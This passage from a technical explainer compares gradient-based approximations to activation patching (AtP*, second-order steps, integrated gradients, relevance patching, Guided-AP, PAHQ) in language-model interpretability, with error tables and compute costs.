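To find such components, AtP* sets the gradient through one layer at a time to zero and recomputes all the estimates. For each component, it then adds up the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. If the indirect effect in the example passes through a single layer of a 32-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5 and blocking any other gives 0. The final score of 5/31, or 0.16, is far from the true value of 1, but it may be enough to put the component on a shortlist. This step needs an additional backward pass for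 each layer, and Kramár and colleagues found it less useful when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

The scores are meant for shortlisting components, with the highest-ranked ones then patched directly. The tests therefore measure how many forward passes each method needs to find and confirm the most important components, not how close the estimated effects are to the true ones. Attribution patching needed clearly fewer passes than the alternatives, which included patching random subsets and patching blocks of components together. AtP* needed fewer still.

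A shortlist can still omit an important component. Kramár and colleagues check for this by patching random subsets of the omitted components. For each omitted component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect the shortlist could have missed. The method assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, so it may miss two components that can replace each other.

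### How far the estimates are from direct patching

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the size of the errors by patching heads directly in models with up to 9 billion parameters and comparing the results with estimates from several gradient methods. It reports the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects across all heads.

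They propose adding a second-order term, which accounts for how quickly the slope is changing at the original value. For larger patches, they divide the path from the original value to the replacement into equal steps and repeat the calculation at each one. An older alternative, integrated gradients, averages ordinary gradients at several points along the path. Applied to the saturated attention example, the methods give:

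| Method | Predicted change in log-probability | Passes for this component |
|---|---|---|
| Direct patching | −4.40 | 1 forward |
| Attribution patching | −0.02 | Shared by all components |
| One second-order step | −0.10 | 2 backward |
| Five second-order steps | −4.75 | 10 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 10 midpoints | −4.42 | 10 backward |

A single second-order step barely helps, because near x = 8 the slope is not only tiny but also changing very slowly. The results on real models vary just as much. In this table, "names" is the Michael and Jessica task and "facts" is completing a factual statement:

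| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia 410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
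| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

Across the 14 combinations of model and task, the error of attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69%. Zhang and Wang state that one second-order step reduces the error for attention heads by 72% to 90%. On this measure, only one combination improved by that much. Twelve others improved by 4% to 62%, and one got much worse.

The results on facts are puzzling. With enough points, integrated gradients should match direct patching exactly. Five second-order steps and ten-point integrated gradients agree closely with each other, which suggests that both have nearly converged, but they still differ from direct patching by 41% in one model and 64% in the other. Curvature probably doesn't explain this remaining difference. The direct patch may have changed something that the gradient calculation didn't, such as the head's output at other positions.

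Attribution patching also misranks some heads. The Kendall correlation between estimated and true effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so the method put about 68% to 86% of pairs of heads in the right order. One GPT-2 head that helps to detect repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching understated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The second-order step raised its rank to 12th.

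The bigger difficulty with these corrections is the amount of compute they need. They take at least two backward passes for each head, while patching the head directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients for every head of a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 25 GPU-days per task, yet they patched all the heads of such models to obtain their reference scores. They suggest correcting only the heads whose second-order term is large relative to the first estimate, but calculating that term for every head takes most of the compute needed for the correction. For individual heads, it makes more sense to choose a shortlist with attribution patching and then patch those heads directly.

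### Cheaper improvements and the benchmark for circuits

Some refinements of attribution patching still need little compute. EAP-IG, the method that Elimadi used, computes gradients at a few points as the whole input moves from one prompt to the other. With five points, it needs about five backward passes in total for all connections. However, everything in the network changes along the path, so the result no longer converges to the effect of patching one component alone.

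Relevance patching replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for tracing an output back through a network. Jafari and colleagues (2025) report in *RelP* that it needs the same three passes as attribution patching. For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large on the name task, its estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.956 with direct patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gap is probably this large only for big components like whole layers. Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work better for heads and neurons, because a linear approximation is more accurate for smaller changes.

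The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a set of connections reproduces the model's behaviour when the rest are ablated, so a high score doesn't mean that a method estimates individual effects accurately. GIM, for example, was designed with this kind of test in mind, but when Zhang and Wang compared its estimates for single heads with direct patching, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

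### Correcting the estimates with a few ablations

Researchers can patch some components directly, measure the errors in the estimates for those components, and use them to adjust the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) call their version Guided-AP in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. The method resembles the correction of fitted surrogates described earlier, except that the proxy is a gradient estimate.

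For a single prompt, the method uses part of its budget to measure a sample of components with both large and small estimated effects. It adds the median error in this sample to the estimate for every component that remains unmeasured. It uses the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

The median works better than the mean because a few components have very large errors. If five unmeasured neurons have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.60, the total error is 0.73. Adding the median error of 0.03 to each estimate would lower the total error to 0.60, while adding the mean error of 0.146 would raise it to 0.91.

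With 256 direct measurements per layer of Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same running time only on the largest estimates. However, adding the same amount to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their order, so it won't help a researcher decide which of those neurons to examine next.

The gains were larger for averages over many prompts of one task, because a head's error tends to be similar from prompt to prompt. Guided-AP patches heads directly on a set of calibration prompts, averages each head's error and adds that average to the head's average estimate on new prompts. For factual completion in two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this cut the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79% with no ablations on the new prompts. Using the calibration measurements alone as estimates of the average effects was 6 to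 15 times less accurate. Zhang and colleagues project that the correction saves more computation than it uses within a few thousand prompts. A head's errors may differ on another task, which would need its own calibration.

### Low-precision copies of the target

Rounding the target's numbers to fewer bits produces a substitute whose heads correspond to the target's. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested such substitutes with ACDC, an algorithm that finds a circuit by ablating one connection at a time and discarding the ones that barely affect the output.

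Rounding everything from 32 bits to 8 did not work. Between 8 and 16, the 8-bit format used can represent only whole numbers. If a head adds 0.4 to a running total of 10, the sum rounds back to 10, and removing the head appears to change nothing. Small differences in the final output can also round to zero, so ACDC discards connections that matter.

PAHQ keeps the head under test at 32 bits, the other heads at 8 bits and the rest of the network at 16. ACDC tests connections in a known order, so the computer can load the next head's 32-bit weights while it runs the low-precision calculations. On GPT-2, PAHQ cut running time by about 80% and memory use by over 30%.

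Wang and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a connection in the accepted circuit ranks above one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Full-precision ACDC scored 0.97 to 0.98 on the name task. PAHQ's AUC was more than 40% higher than that of plain 8-bit rounding, so plain rounding scored at most about 0.71. They report that PAHQ maintains the faithfulness of full-precision ACDC. AUC only measures how well a ranking matches the accepted circuit, so it doesn't show how much the rounding changes the effect of each ablation.

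The tests covered only GPT-2 and two smaller models, with two and four layers. Rounding errors could build up differently in a network with 80 layers. The saving would probably also be smaller on current large models, which usually already run at 16 bits or fewer.
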